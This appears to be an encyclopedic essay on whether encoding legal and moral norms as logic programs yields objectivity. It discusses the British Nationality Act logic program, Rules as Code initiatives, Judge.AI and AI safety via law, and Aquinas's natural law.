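# Formalising ethical and legal norms for machine reasoning, and whether this yields objectivity

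## Codified norms, and three meanings of objectivity

Formalising norms means translating rules of law or morality into a language with exact rules of inference, so that a machine can draw conclusions from them. Much of the work is practical. Benefit agencies want software that applies statutes, and engineers want cars that obey traffic law. An older and larger hope is that a machine reasoning only from a complete code of what people must, may and must not do would judge more objectively than people do.

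Many people have wanted formalised norms to yield objectivity because human judgment is inconsistent and partial. Two judges can reach opposite results on the same facts, and one judge can treat a case differently in the early morning than at the end of a long list. People favour friends, relatives and those who resemble them, often without knowing it. Several advisers may give different answers to the same moral problem. Edlin, in *Common Law Judging* (2016), describes a common assumption that subjectivity and objectivity are opposites, and that subjectivity is a vice in a judge and objectivity a virtue. Anyone who shares that assumption will find a machine attractive, since it has no relatives to favour and does not get tired.

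Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the hope its best-known form in the seventeenth century. He planned a notation in which every sign would have one fixed meaning. According to Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), this would let people reason in ethics more or less as they do in geometry, and a fallacy would show up as a mistake in calculation. In a 1685 passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Let Us Calculate*, Leibniz wrote that people in a dispute could simply say "Let us calculate" and see who was right.

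### Norms, codes and programs

A norm is a statement of what people must, may or must not do, as opposed to what is the case. In an invented example, a state pays a supplement to people on low incomes but excludes anyone "living with another person as a couple". Anna claims the supplement. She shares a flat with Ben, her former partner. They separated a year ago, but neither can afford to move out. They sleep in separate rooms, split the rent, shop together and eat together most evenings. Two officials, Clark and Davies, receive the same file. Clark refuses the claim because Anna and Ben run one household, while Davies allows it because the relationship is over.

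The couple rule is positive law, meaning law that some authority has laid down. A person who calls the rule unjust is appealing to some other standard, perhaps that a state should not make poor people pay for sharing a home. Believers in natural law hold that some standards of this other kind bind everyone, and that people can know them by reason, whether or not any legislature has enacted them.

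Codification is the writing of a body of norms as one ordered text. A codified rule is still a sentence in ordinary language, and a clerk has to read it. Formalisation, or encoding, goes further, and for the couple rule it might produce something like this:

- If x and y have shared an address and household costs for six months or more, then x and y are a couple.
- If x and y are a couple, then x is not entitled to the supplement.

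The line about entitlement follows the statute closely. The programmers supplied the definition of a couple, which appears nowhere in the statute, because a program cannot apply a word until someone ties it to the data in the file. Given Anna's file, the program returns a refusal, as Clark did.

Real codes are similarly hard to formalise. Joe Collenette, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher formalised the UK Highway Code, and Dennis described the results at a seminar reported in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023). The Highway Code separates what drivers legally "must" do from what they "should" do, so its rules differ in force as well as in content. It also includes an instruction to be considerate to other road users, which means following norms that the text does not list. Researchers often encode such material using deontic logic, the logic of obligation,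 permission and prohibition, together with defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them.

### What a correct inference leaves open

Either official can check the lease to confirm the fact that Anna and Ben share an address. No lease can establish that Anna must not receive the supplement, because that is a norm. However many facts the officials collect, they cannot conclude what they ought to do unless at least one of their premises is a norm.

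The sociologist Max Weber based his view of social science on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he held that a social scientist could recommend effective means to a given policy goal, but that it was not the role of science to examine whether the goal was worth having. An economist who followed Weber could measure how much money the couple rule saves and how many claimants move out of shared flats because of it, but would treat it as a separate question whether the state should assess two adults as if they shared their money.

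The line between describing and evaluating is less clear in practice than in Weber's principle, because some words do both. "Couple" is one, and mental health law has a more serious example. Burch and Furman (2019), in *Objectivity in science and law*, note that the European Court of Human Rights requires "objective medical evidence" before a state may detain somebody as being of unsound mind, while even some defenders of psychiatry think the concept of mental disorder contains a value judgment that nobody can remove. A programmer who encodes a word like this has to make a value judgment too, whether or not anyone notices.

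Logic has a matching distinction between an argument that is valid and one whose premises are also true. Clark's reasoning, set out in full, runs:

1. Nobody who lives with another person as a couple is entitled to the supplement.
2. Anna lives with another person as a couple.
3. Therefore Anna is not entitled to the supplement.

If C stands for "lives with another person as a couple", E for "is entitled" and a for Anna, the argument infers ¬Ea from ∀x(Cx → ¬Ex) and Ca. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true. Validity depends only on form, so the argument would remain valid if "owns a bicycle" replaced "lives with another person as a couple", even though no legislature has enacted such a rule. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

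Davies accepts Clark's logic but denies premise 2. A campaigner against the rule might accept premise 2, and accept that premise 1 correctly reports the positive law, but still deny that anyone ought to treat Anna this way. A machine that checks inferences would find no error to support either objection. Defenders of Bayesian statistics, which represents evidence by degrees of belief, rely on the same limit of logic when critics object that the starting beliefs are subjective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach reply that deductive logic also shows only what follows from premises, not whether the premises are true.

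Some philosophers doubt that a norm can be true or false. They can read "true" in the last two paragraphs as "in force" when the premise is positive law, and as "justified" when it is a moral claim. On either reading, an inference can be correct even if its premise is not.

### Three things people mean by "objective"

Whether the program has judged Anna's case objectively depends on what "objectively" means. Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, calls current usage "hopelessly but revealingly confused", since people apply the word to metaphysics, to methods and to morals. Jurists had worked out codes of impartiality and disinterestedness well before anyone called these ideals objectivity. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, writers began to do so only around the turn of the nineteenth century, and the modern sense reached the dictionaries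 of the major European languages around 1850. Calling a program objective can therefore mean any of three things.

The most ambitious meaning is objectivity of content, where a norm is right or valid independently of what anyone believes or prefers. This can hold of legal rules as well as moral ones, though in a different way. The couple rule exists only because a legislature enacted it, but Kramer (2007) argues in *Objectivity and Law's Moral Authority* that the nature of a legal norm never depends on what observers take it to be, even if the observers are the system's own officials, judging individually or together. If he is right, every official in the country could agree with Clark about Anna and still be mistaken. Upendra (2013), reviewing Kramer's *Moral Realism as a Moral Doctrine*, explains that Kramer makes a stronger claim about basic moral principles, that neither their existence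 nor their content depends on anybody's mind.

Much legal philosophy ties this kind of objectivity to determinacy, the idea that the law fixes a single correct answer to a dispute. Ronald Dworkin thought the law did this even in most hard cases. On his account, the right answer for Anna would be the one that best fits the law's institutional history and gives that history its best moral justification. Brian Leiter also wants determinate answers, but would base them on legal facts rather than moral ones. Burch and Furman find both versions too demanding for a messy human practice. They add that determinacy is all or nothing, whereas lawyers sensibly call one procedure more objective than another. Upendra credits Kramer with distinguishing a question that has no correct answer from one whose correct answer nobody can demonstrate, which gives defenders of right answers a partial reply. The disagreement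 between Clark and Davies is compatible with either kind of question.

Impartiality concerns the decider. A decision is impartial when the decider is not swayed by sympathy, interest or any feature that the norm leaves irrelevant. Daston quotes Adam Smith's picture of someone who looks at two competing interests "with the eyes of a third person" unconnected to either party. Suppose Davies was at school with Anna and wants her to have the money. Davies's decision is then partial, though it may still be the correct reading of the rule. The program has no personal ties to Anna, so it processes her file as it would a stranger's, provided its inputs and definitions bring in nothing that the rule leaves irrelevant.

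The program's impartiality cannot improve the rule. Suppose Ben keeps his wages to himself, and many claimants live with partners who do the same. The rule then takes money from claimants because of income they never see. Those who think this unjust will think it equally unjust when a machine does it without regard to who the claimants are. The machine is still impartial, because impartiality requires the decider to attend to whatever the rule makes relevant, and this rule makes living as a couple relevant.

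The remaining meaning of objectivity is uniformity, which requires that different deciders, or the same decider on different days, reach the same answer from the same facts. Clark and Davies fail this test even if both are completely impartial. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the corresponding ideal in science "mechanical objectivity", their term for the nineteenth-century effort to replace individual discretion with invariable routines, using tools such as photography and self-registering instruments.

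Governments have had their own reasons to want such routines. The Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would come automatically rather than through party bargaining. In studies summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian Theodore Porter examined actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. He argues that officials turn to quantified procedures when they are weak, because an agency without the standing to defend its experts' judgment has to show the public a rule. On this account, a benefits office suspected of favouritism has a motive to buy the program even if Davies reads the statute better.

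Uniformity is the easiest of the three to obtain from a machine and the easiest to overrate. The history of the thermometer shows why. Mercury, air and water expand differently, so early instruments that matched at the freezing and boiling points of water gave different readings in between, and nobody had a true thermometer to check them against. According to Hasok Chang's account, again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators chose air thermometers because these agreed best with others of their own type. This gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature. A thousand copies of the benefits program will likewise agree about Anna because they are identical, so their agreement is no evidence that the legislature counted sharing rent and suppers for six months as living as a couple. Davies can still dispute that reading,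 however consistently the program applies it.

The price index also depends on a value judgment. It removed the bargaining from each increase, but the economists who construct such an index assume that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, which the philosopher Julian Reiss regards as a controversial ethical claim. The judgment moved from the yearly negotiation into the design of the index, much as in Anna's case it moved from the official's decision into the definition of a couple.

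Dividing objectivity into three meanings is a simplification. Heather Douglas has counted eight senses for scientific processes alone, and researchers at the Essex Autonomy Project found at least six in law. But writers with quite different purposes draw the same main divisions. Greenawalt's *Law and Objectivity* (1992) has separate parts on whether legal questions have determinate answers, how the law treats people, and how law relates to broader sources such as cultural morality. In *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority* (1993), Coleman and Leiter address the charge that law is not determinate, objective or neutral, and treat the three as distinct ideals. Kramer's longer list for ethics includes mind-independence, impartiality, agreement between individuals, and "uniform applicability", which is a property of norms and should not be confused with uniformity among deciders.

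Some accounts try to reunite the meanings of objectivity. Inkeri Koskinen proposes that people call science objective when someone has averted an important risk of error that comes from human failings such as bias or illusion. People don't describe errors from a broken instrument as a lack of objectivity. Burch and Furman extend the idea to law by adding practical risks, which they call phronetic. Their account explains rather well why a program that removes Davies's friendship and Clark's tiredness from the decision looks objective. But the people who wrote the rule and those who defined "couple" had failings too, and the program applies whatever those failings produced. Ian Hacking would drop the word "objectivity" and ask only which particular errors someone has controlled, which is at least a good habit when assessing the couple rule.

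Researchers take four positions on the old hope that formalising norms yields objectivity. Some argue that encoding enacted law makes its application objective, because the same rule then applies in the same way to every claimant. Others argue, more boldly, that reason can derive the moral law itself, which programmers can then encode. A third group would have designers aim instead at impartiality, or at legitimacy, meaning that the people who live under a decision have good grounds to accept the authority behind it. Sceptics answer that nobody can write norms down completely, partly because general words such as "couple" have open texture, with clear cases and doubtful ones that no definition settles in advance.

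## The case that encoding law makes its application objective

Formalists think that whoever decides a case should apply the stated rule and nothing else. Turning a statute into a program appeals to them because the same facts then give the same result, no matter who the claimant is or how many cases were processed before. Anyone who doubts the result can read the rules and follow each step, which they can't do with an official's private reasoning. The official only enters facts, and so has no discretion to abuse.

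Removing discretion also makes favouritism easier to prove. Davies, who was at school with Anna and wants her to have the supplement, can allow her claim on the ground that two people who have separated are not a couple. That reading of the rule is defensible, so a supervisor who suspects favouritism cannot prove it. Once the rule is code, Davies can help Anna only by entering something false, such as a different address, which an auditor can check against the lease.

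This argument concerns only uniformity and impartiality. A formalist may think the couple rule is foolish and still want officials to apply it to everyone alike and leave any repeal to the legislature.

### A statute as a program

The standard example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), for which computer scientists at Imperial College London turned most of the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship into logical rules. They chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that no court decisions had yet complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules, and ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

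They used the form of logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions: A if B₁ and B₂ and … Bₙ. A fact is simply a rule with no conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. Commencement was 1 January 1983, and the Act counts that day itself as "after commencement". With the wording slightly simplified, the encoding runs:

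- x acquires British citizenship on date y under section 1(1) if x was born in the UK, and x was born on date y, and y is on or after commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y.
- x has a parent who qualifies on date y if z is a parent of x, and on that date z is a British citizen.
- x has a parent who qualifies on date y if z is a parent of x, and on that date z is settled in the UK.
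- z is a parent of x if z is the mother of x.
- z is a parent of x if z is the father of x.

The letters are variables that can stand for any person or date. Each "or" in the statute becomes two rules with the same conclusion. Under a further rule, x is a citizen on a given date if x is alive then, acquired citizenship on or before that date and has not ceased to be a citizen in between.

Sergot and colleagues show a run of the program in which the user asks whether Peter, an invented child, is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions that would establish it, and prompts the user for a fact whenever it reaches a condition that no rule covers.

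1. Peter is a citizen on that date if he is alive, has acquired citizenship and has not lost it. The user confirms that he is alive.
2. He acquired citizenship under section 1(1) if he was born in the UK on or after commencement to a qualifying parent. The user enters a UK birth on 3 May 1983, and the program compares the dates.
3. The user names William as the father. William qualifies if he was himself a British citizen on 3 May 1983, which sends the program to section 11(1). Under that section, people who were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies just before commencement, and had the right of abode, became British citizens at commencement. The user confirms both conditions for 31 December 1982.
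4. The user confirms that Peter has never renounced citizenship and that nobody has deprived him of it. The program returns the answer that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

The user can type "why" at any point to see which rule prompted a question, and "how" at the end to see the whole derivation. This is what formalists mean when they call the reasoning open to inspection. The derivation is a proof from facts and rules, so the user's opinion of William does not affect the answer. Anyone who rejects the answer has to reject one of those facts or rules, and can point to which.

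The proof shows that a conclusion is right only if the rules are right, however, and the programmers reached those by trial and error. Their first version of section 1(1) concluded only that x is a citizen. But section 1(3) lets certain children register if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2), so the programmers had to go back and make the rules record the section and the date. Later sections make a man the "father" of his legitimate children only, and allow a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, so they had to change "z is a parent of x" to "z is a parent of x on date y" everywhere it occurred. Sergot and colleagues compare the encoded Act to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A mathematician can prove rigorously what follows from axioms, but has no equally rigorous method for justifying the axioms themselves. Encoding the law makes its application uniform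 only after somebody has chosen the rules, and it would take an experiment to find out whether two teams would choose the same ones.

The programmers thought much of the benefit did not depend on computers. Writing a statute in logical form exposes ambiguities and lets drafters work out the consequences of a rule before it comes into force. Layman Allen had argued this in 1957, and Home Office officials who had helped draft the Nationality Act raised a similar point when they saw the program in January 1984.

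### What the program cannot show

Statutes contain many exceptions. Section 11(2), for instance, denies citizenship to some people who would otherwise get it under section 11(1). To apply section 11(1) with complete rigour, an official would have to prove that William falls under no exception, which is often impossible. The programmers used negation as failure, a method in which the program treats "not Q" as established when every way of showing Q has failed. If nothing in the rules or the data puts William within the exception, the program treats him as outside it.

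People reason this way when they see no train listed at three in the morning on a timetable and conclude that there isn't one. The inference is safe only if the timetable is complete. Logicians call the corresponding assumption about a database the closed world assumption. Sergot and colleagues warn that this assumption is risky in law because finding every provision that bears on a case is notoriously difficult.

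One of them, Kowalski, returned to the problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). Kowalski points out that when a statute provides that A holds *if* B, negation as failure adds that A holds *only if* B, whether or not the legislature meant that. Kowalski suggests allowing negation as failure only where someone has declared that the listed ways of satisfying a concept are the only ones. Section 37(4) of the Nationality Act makes such a declaration by providing that nobody can have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act.

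The clause on abandoned infants shows what can go wrong. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose somebody finds a baby, Rose, on a church step, and nobody knows who her parents are. Parliament plainly wanted Rose to be a citizen. The programmers' first draft made it a condition that

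not [x was not born to a parent who qualifies].

In ordinary logic the two negations cancel out, so Rose would need proof of a qualifying parent, which the clause was meant to spare her. Reading both as negation as failure is no better. The program cannot show that Rose has a qualifying parent, because her parentage is unknown, so it treats "Rose was not born to a parent who qualifies" as established. But the clause applies only if that statement cannot be established, so the program does not count Rose as a citizen.

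The two kinds of default point in opposite directions. If P stands for "born to a parent who qualifies", then

- negation as failure infers ¬P when the program fails to show P;
- section 1(2) infers P when the program fails to show ¬P.

To get the effect of section 1(2), Sergot and colleagues defined the inner negation separately. The program can show that a child was not born to a qualifying parent only if the child has an identified father and an identified mother, neither of whom qualifies. Neither of Rose's parents has been identified, so the program cannot show this, and she is a citizen. When both parents are known, the user has to tell the program whether either was a citizen or settled, because defining this in full would have taken too many rules.

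Encoding the clause also uncovered a gap in it. A conclusion based on missing information may have to be dropped when the information arrives, a feature logicians call nonmonotonicity. If Rose's parents came forward when she was ten, and neither had been a citizen or settled at her birth, the program would withdraw her citizenship. The Act made no provision for this, and the drafters do not seem to have thought of it. Formalists can fairly count the discovery as a success for their method, although logic could not determine what ought to happen to Rose.

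Kowalski gives an example in which a faulty encoding would matter even more. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State may not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. A coder might write this as "if the Secretary of State has deprived x of citizenship, then the Secretary of State is satisfied about the public good". The program would then infer from any deprivation that the minister had been properly satisfied, even though the subsection is meant to limit the minister's power. Kowalski instead treats the subsection as an integrity constraint, a condition that no acceptable state of the database may violate. In practice this means adding the minister's satisfaction as a further condition to every rule that permits deprivation.

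### Good character and the minister's discretion

The Act leaves some phrases undefined, among them "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", and Sergot and colleagues did not try to define them. They observed that such phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail, while the main route to citizenship depends on concrete things like dates and places of birth. The simplest treatment was to assume that the vague phrase applies and return a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The user then has to decide whether Peter is of good character. They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, but left them out.

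They handled discretion in a similar way. One clause allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read a period of twelve months as six years. The program has one rule for the twelve-month period and another for the six-year period, which has the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it.

So the claim that encoding leaves no discretion to abuse holds for section 1(1) but fails for other parts of the same Act, where the legislature has granted discretion that a program cannot remove. Section 44(2) excuses ministers from giving reasons for their discretionary decisions, and Kowalski lists it among the provisions that ordinary if-then rules cannot capture. The programmers insisted that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, and had only implemented rules so that a machine could apply them to individual cases.

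### Newer tools and official code

Researchers still build systems on this pattern, using logics that handle exceptions and doubt better. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code in answer-set programming. An answer set is, roughly, a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support, and a program may have one, several or none. In the encoding, R commits snatch theft against V if R steals an object from V and uses violence on the object, and violence against V's person has not been shown. If there was such violence, the offence becomes robbery.

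The line between the two offences depends partly on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, which no instrument measures. The 1986 program would have left the matter to the user. Dovier and colleagues instead list several possible levels of adherence and let the program choose any of them. It produces a separate answer set for each level, showing the verdicts open to the court. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user can add a constraint that removes the levels it rules out. The system can also learn rules from earlier verdicts, and it labels them as learned because past judgments in Italy guide courts without becoming part of the code. Dovier and colleagues recommend the system as an aid to judges and advise against letting it decide alone.

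They translated the articles into logic by hand, after consulting lawyers. When they asked ChatGPT to encode the concept of physical adherence, it produced rules about when a thief gains control of the object, which is a different question. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to check the encoding against the law.

Mecellem, a Turkish proposal for legal AI, is modelled on the Mecelle, the Ottoman Empire's codification of civil law, prepared under the jurist Ahmet Cevdet Pasha. According to Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı (2026), in *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*, the Mecelle's drafters meant to narrow judges' room for subjective interpretation, without eliminating it, by giving everybody one text to cite. The three, who work for the company NewMind AI, see the same problem returning now that lawyers use AI tools built on different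 methods and assumptions. Their system does not turn the Mecelle's articles into rules of inference. It sorts legal knowledge into layers, keeping statutes, case law and doctrine apart from such things as the parties' intentions and commercial custom, and reconnects them for each query. Kardeş and colleagues share the formalist's concern that deciders differ, but argue that codification is insufficient by itself because legal meaning depends on context.

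Governments have taken up the remedy more directly, under the name "Rules as Code". The OECD (2020) adopted a definition of the phrase as drafting legislation, regulation and policy in languages that computers can read and use. Officials would write the code while they write the law. Rapson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy*, add that agencies could then simulate a policy's effects before adopting it, much as Allen had hoped to do with symbolic logic.

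More recent official plans give the code less legal authority. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) uses "Law as Code" to mean a state-authorised, executable version of the law in force, with links back to the text, which alone is binding. At present each authority and each software vendor translates the same statute for itself, and the translations differ. Two agencies with different programs can therefore disagree about Anna just as Clark and Davies do, and each agency will repeat its reading, right or wrong, in thousands of cases. A single official encoding would end these disagreements between programs.

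Germany has taken steps towards building one. In June 2026 its federal digital ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, invited bids for software to support Law as Code in lawmaking, worth up to €4 million over 48 months. Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, reports that the country's digital ministers have since agreed on a three-year trial involving federal, state and local government, due to start in early 2027. Other efforts are smaller. In a report to the island's States Assembly (2026), Jersey's legislative drafters describe work on a hybrid that uses a chatbot as the interface to a rule-based reasoning system. In March 2026 a European conference launched an action plan for shared standards and joint experiments, according to Digital Government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (2026).

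The status of an official encoding is less settled than the plans suggest. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, initiated the OECD consultation, which promises that Law as Code will not affect how anyone interprets the law. Yet SPRIND's *Law as Code* presents the project as a way for the state to determine "with binding effect" how people are to understand and apply law digitally. If all benefits offices ran the same official code, they would apply its interpretation of "couple" to every claimant, and only those who could afford to go to court could challenge it.

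It is also too early to know how much consistency these projects will deliver. In Germany the gain is still only predicted. The Australian platform GovCMS advises agencies to begin with a small piece of legislation that suits the method, and Sergot and colleagues likewise picked a self-contained Act with no case law. This is a sensible way to start, but success with such a statute is weak evidence that the method will work on others.

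### Two arguments that go further

Some writers want machines to do much more than apply nationality law to easy cases. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025) presents a thought experiment to textualists, who hold that judges should follow the meaning of a statute's words regardless of what its authors privately intended. In a new democratic republic founded in 2030, human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether a planned action is legal, and if they are later prosecuted, the ruling will match the advice exactly. Case law, judges and lawyers disappear. Kieffaber asks the reader to assume that all this works, so experiments on real AI judges do not affect the argument.

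Kieffaber claims that textualists have to call this republic a utopia. They defend their method by appealing to democracy, legitimacy and several other values, but Kieffaber argues that these all reduce to predictability. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, wrote that no law was worthy of the name without it. Judge.AI is more predictable than any court. Americans might object that their constitution separates powers and stops federal courts from giving advisory opinions, but Kieffaber replies that such arrangements exist to contain human error, so a country without human judges can drop them. On this argument, anyone who still objects must be relying on a view about what is morally good, which textualists are not supposed to consider.

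The argument works against a textualist who cares only about predictability, but probably few do. If a republic settled every unclear word by a list of coin tosses published in advance, its rulings would be perfectly predictable and free of the whim that Kieffaber thinks disqualifies a despot. A textualist would still reject them because they ignore what the words mean. Kieffaber's machine avoids this objection only because the thought experiment also stipulates that it interprets words with perfect accuracy. That stipulation assumes the words are determinate, so that there is always an answer for the machine to find, and much of the argument's force comes from this assumption rather than from predictability.

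Unlike Kieffaber, who leaves the objective good to moralists, Johnston (2023) wants codified law to supply an AI system's values as well as its verdicts. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* argues that effective legal systems are the best way to make AI safe, and defines law broadly enough to include contracts, professional codes and the rules of chess. Its central premise is that democratic law and consensus ethics are essentially equivalent. According to Johnston, people invented both to promote their wellbeing, and both express values a society has agreed on through reasoning and negotiation. Johnston describes a legal system as a core of moral values and a shell of detailed rules that work out their consequences, and holds that the core should prevail where the two conflict.

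If the premise is true, an AI system that obeys the law is already following the ethics of its society. Johnston prefers this to having machines learn values by watching people, because people often behave badly and it is hard to tell what a neural network has learned. Law is a "white box" that anyone can inspect. Johnston would start from existing law and add a few rules proposed by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for example that an AI system must disclose that it is not human. The hypothetical machine that converts the planet into paperclips would break laws on finance, competition and pollution long before it succeeded, and the authorities could step in.

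The equivalence is weaker than it sounds. Johnston says that law and ethics *should* reflect the agreement of a large majority of those affected, and offers remedies for laws that conflict with public opinion or wellbeing. These remedies would be unnecessary if such conflicts never arose. Johnston also claims that a powerful minority cannot game the law for selfish ends, but concedes earlier in the paper that critics rightly fault legal systems for being open to gaming. The argument is more persuasive as a case for a procedure in which societies write down their shared values and keep correcting them, though this procedure could still produce unjust laws. It also would not show that the content of law or ethics is objective, since Johnston regards both as human creations.

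Neither argument depends on formalisation in the strict sense. Johnston asks for laws to be "formally codified", by which Johnston means written down in open and authoritative repositories. Johnston thought in 2023 that language models could nearly understand legal texts as written, so a wholesale move to computational encodings might be unnecessary, and left the details of implementation aside. Judge.AI also reads ordinary statutes. Both proposals therefore give up the derivation that Peter's user could see by typing "how". Users can still inspect the statute, but the model that reads it is a neural network, and Johnston elsewhere calls neural networks opaque.

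### The phrases left to the user

Peter's case was easy because it depended on questions such as whether 3 May 1983 falls after 1 January 1983. People go to court over whether someone is of good character or had a reasonable excuse, and the 1986 program leaves those questions to the user. Suppose Clark and Davies run a similar program on Anna's file, and it prompts them to enter whether she lives with Ben as a couple. If Clark enters yes and Davies enters no, the program will produce valid proofs of opposite conclusions.

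*The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, makes this objection. Only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what a vague concept means, so a result based on the user's own interpretation may differ from a judge's. The program also leaves out case law, which records how judges have answered such questions. The Nationality Act had no case law in the summer of 1983, but case law builds up as a statute ages.

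The programmers reply that isolating the vague phrases is itself a gain. Clark and Davies now know that they disagree about only one word in the file. A supervisor can compare how officials have answered that one question across hundreds of claims, and an appeal tribunal can go straight to it. The six-month definition of a couple gave more uniform results, but only by answering the disputed question in advance, where neither Anna nor the officials could see it. The OECD consultation likewise says that interpretive and discretionary elements should stay visible and that coders should not silently turn them into fixed rules.

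This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes part of the formalist case. Davies keeps the discretion to favour a school friend unless the program defines "couple", and then a programmer has made a choice that the legislature did not. The formalist has to accept one of these outcomes for each vague word. How often that happens will vary by statute. A rule about age or date of birth may settle nearly every case without depending on a doubtful word, whereas the couple rule depends on one as soon as two former partners share a flat.

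Coders also have to recognise a vague word before they can isolate it. "Newborn infant" seems concrete until someone finds an abandoned three-week-old baby. Sergot and colleagues note that if they had built their program from the bottom up, they would have had to classify the concept from the outset as either definable or basic. Starting from the top let them postpone the question, but an official handling the baby's case would have to answer it.

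## The case that moral law can be derived by reason and then encoded

A formalist who thinks the couple rule is unjust can only ask the legislature to repeal it. Moral rationalists believe that people can use reason to judge the rule itself. In their view, some norms bind every rational agent, and people can discover these norms by thinking, much as they discover theorems. If they are right, programmers could encode those norms instead of one country's statutes. The resulting machine would have objectivity of content as well as uniformity.

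Thomas Aquinas, Immanuel Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth each offered a starting point for deriving moral law by reason. Computer scientists have put Kant's and Gewirth's arguments into formal logic, so readers can see exactly which premises those arguments depend on.

### Natural law and its exceptions

Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, starts from the precept that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. According to Viola's *Aquinas (On Natural Law)*, this precept plays the same role in reasoning about action as the principle of noncontradiction does in reasoning about facts. It makes such reasoning possible but doesn't specify which things are good. To identify them, Aquinas turns to natural inclinations. Humans are inclined to preserve themselves, as every substance is; to have and raise young, as other animals are; and, as rational beings, to live in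 society and seek the truth, above all about God. Reason recognises the objects of these inclinations as goods, which gives Aquinas a set of basic values but not yet a list of norms.

More specific precepts come from asking whether a type of action helps or harms those goods. Homicide destroys the good of life, so reason forbids it. Aquinas calls precepts like this conclusions "as it were", because they depend on the first principles but don't follow from them as strictly as a theorem follows from axioms. Viola contrasts this with the view of later natural lawyers, who hoped for strict deduction. Their version would be easier to program, because on Aquinas's account somebody has to judge how an action bears on an end.

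The best-known modern version is John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks practical reason grasps these goods directly, without deriving them from any other judgment or from human inclinations, which he treats as facts about what people are able to pursue. Viola doubts that one can treat the inclination to act according to reason as a mere fact. Finnis's approach still avoids the charge of deriving morality from biology, and a programmer could enter the seven goods as axioms. But Finnis denies that any common scale measures one basic good against another, so a program would have no scale for weighing knowledge against play when they conflicted.

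Aquinas did not expect specific precepts to hold in every case. In article 4 of question 94 of *Saint Thomas Aquinas' Summa Theologica*, he says that people should usually return goods they hold in trust, but that doing so would be unreasonable if the owner wanted the goods in order to fight against the country. He adds that a precept fails more often as it becomes more detailed. If it also requires the keeper to return the goods with a certain guarantee, or in a certain way, compliance can turn out wrong in more ways. Aristotle had called a similar correction of general laws equity.

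A programmer could write the precept as a defeasible rule to return the goods unless doing so would seriously harm the community. But then a person has to decide what counts as serious harm, and the precept was supposed to guide that decision. Viola explains that, for Aquinas, natural law requires keeping the weapons in those circumstances, so keeping them is not a departure from it. Aquinas holds that the general principles are equally right for everyone and equally known to everyone, while the detailed conclusions are so only in most cases. The principles that are certain enough to encode as axioms are therefore too general to settle a case.

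Natural law also leaves much to legislators. Aquinas thought that a society needs an authority to settle what reason leaves open. For example, officials cannot discover by reflecting on the good of living in society whether six months of shared rent should make Anna and Ben a couple.

### Whether a machine can issue an ordinance of reason

Aquinas defines law as "an ordinance of reason for the common good", made by whoever has care of the community, and publicly announced. The law professor Jeremy Christiansen applies this definition to AI in *Congress.AI*, published in The New Digest. He imagines a lazy congressman who tells a lazy staffer to add something to a large bill on a minor topic. The staffer gives an AI program a one-line prompt and pastes in the dozen pages it produces. Both houses pass the bill and the president signs it, though nobody has read those pages. Christiansen put a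 similar case to people online, and many answered that the pages were obviously law because the constitutional procedure had been followed exactly.

Christiansen argues that a machine cannot, even in principle, produce law in Aquinas's sense. For Aquinas, human law works out what natural law requires in particular circumstances, and natural law is the share that human reason has in God's eternal law. Christiansen argues that a machine has no such share. Legislators often vote for provisions they haven't read, but a lobbyist or staffer has normally thought about them, whereas nobody has if legislators enact an AI draft without review. He is less sceptical when legislators reason through the draft before approving it, though he still thinks that imprudent.

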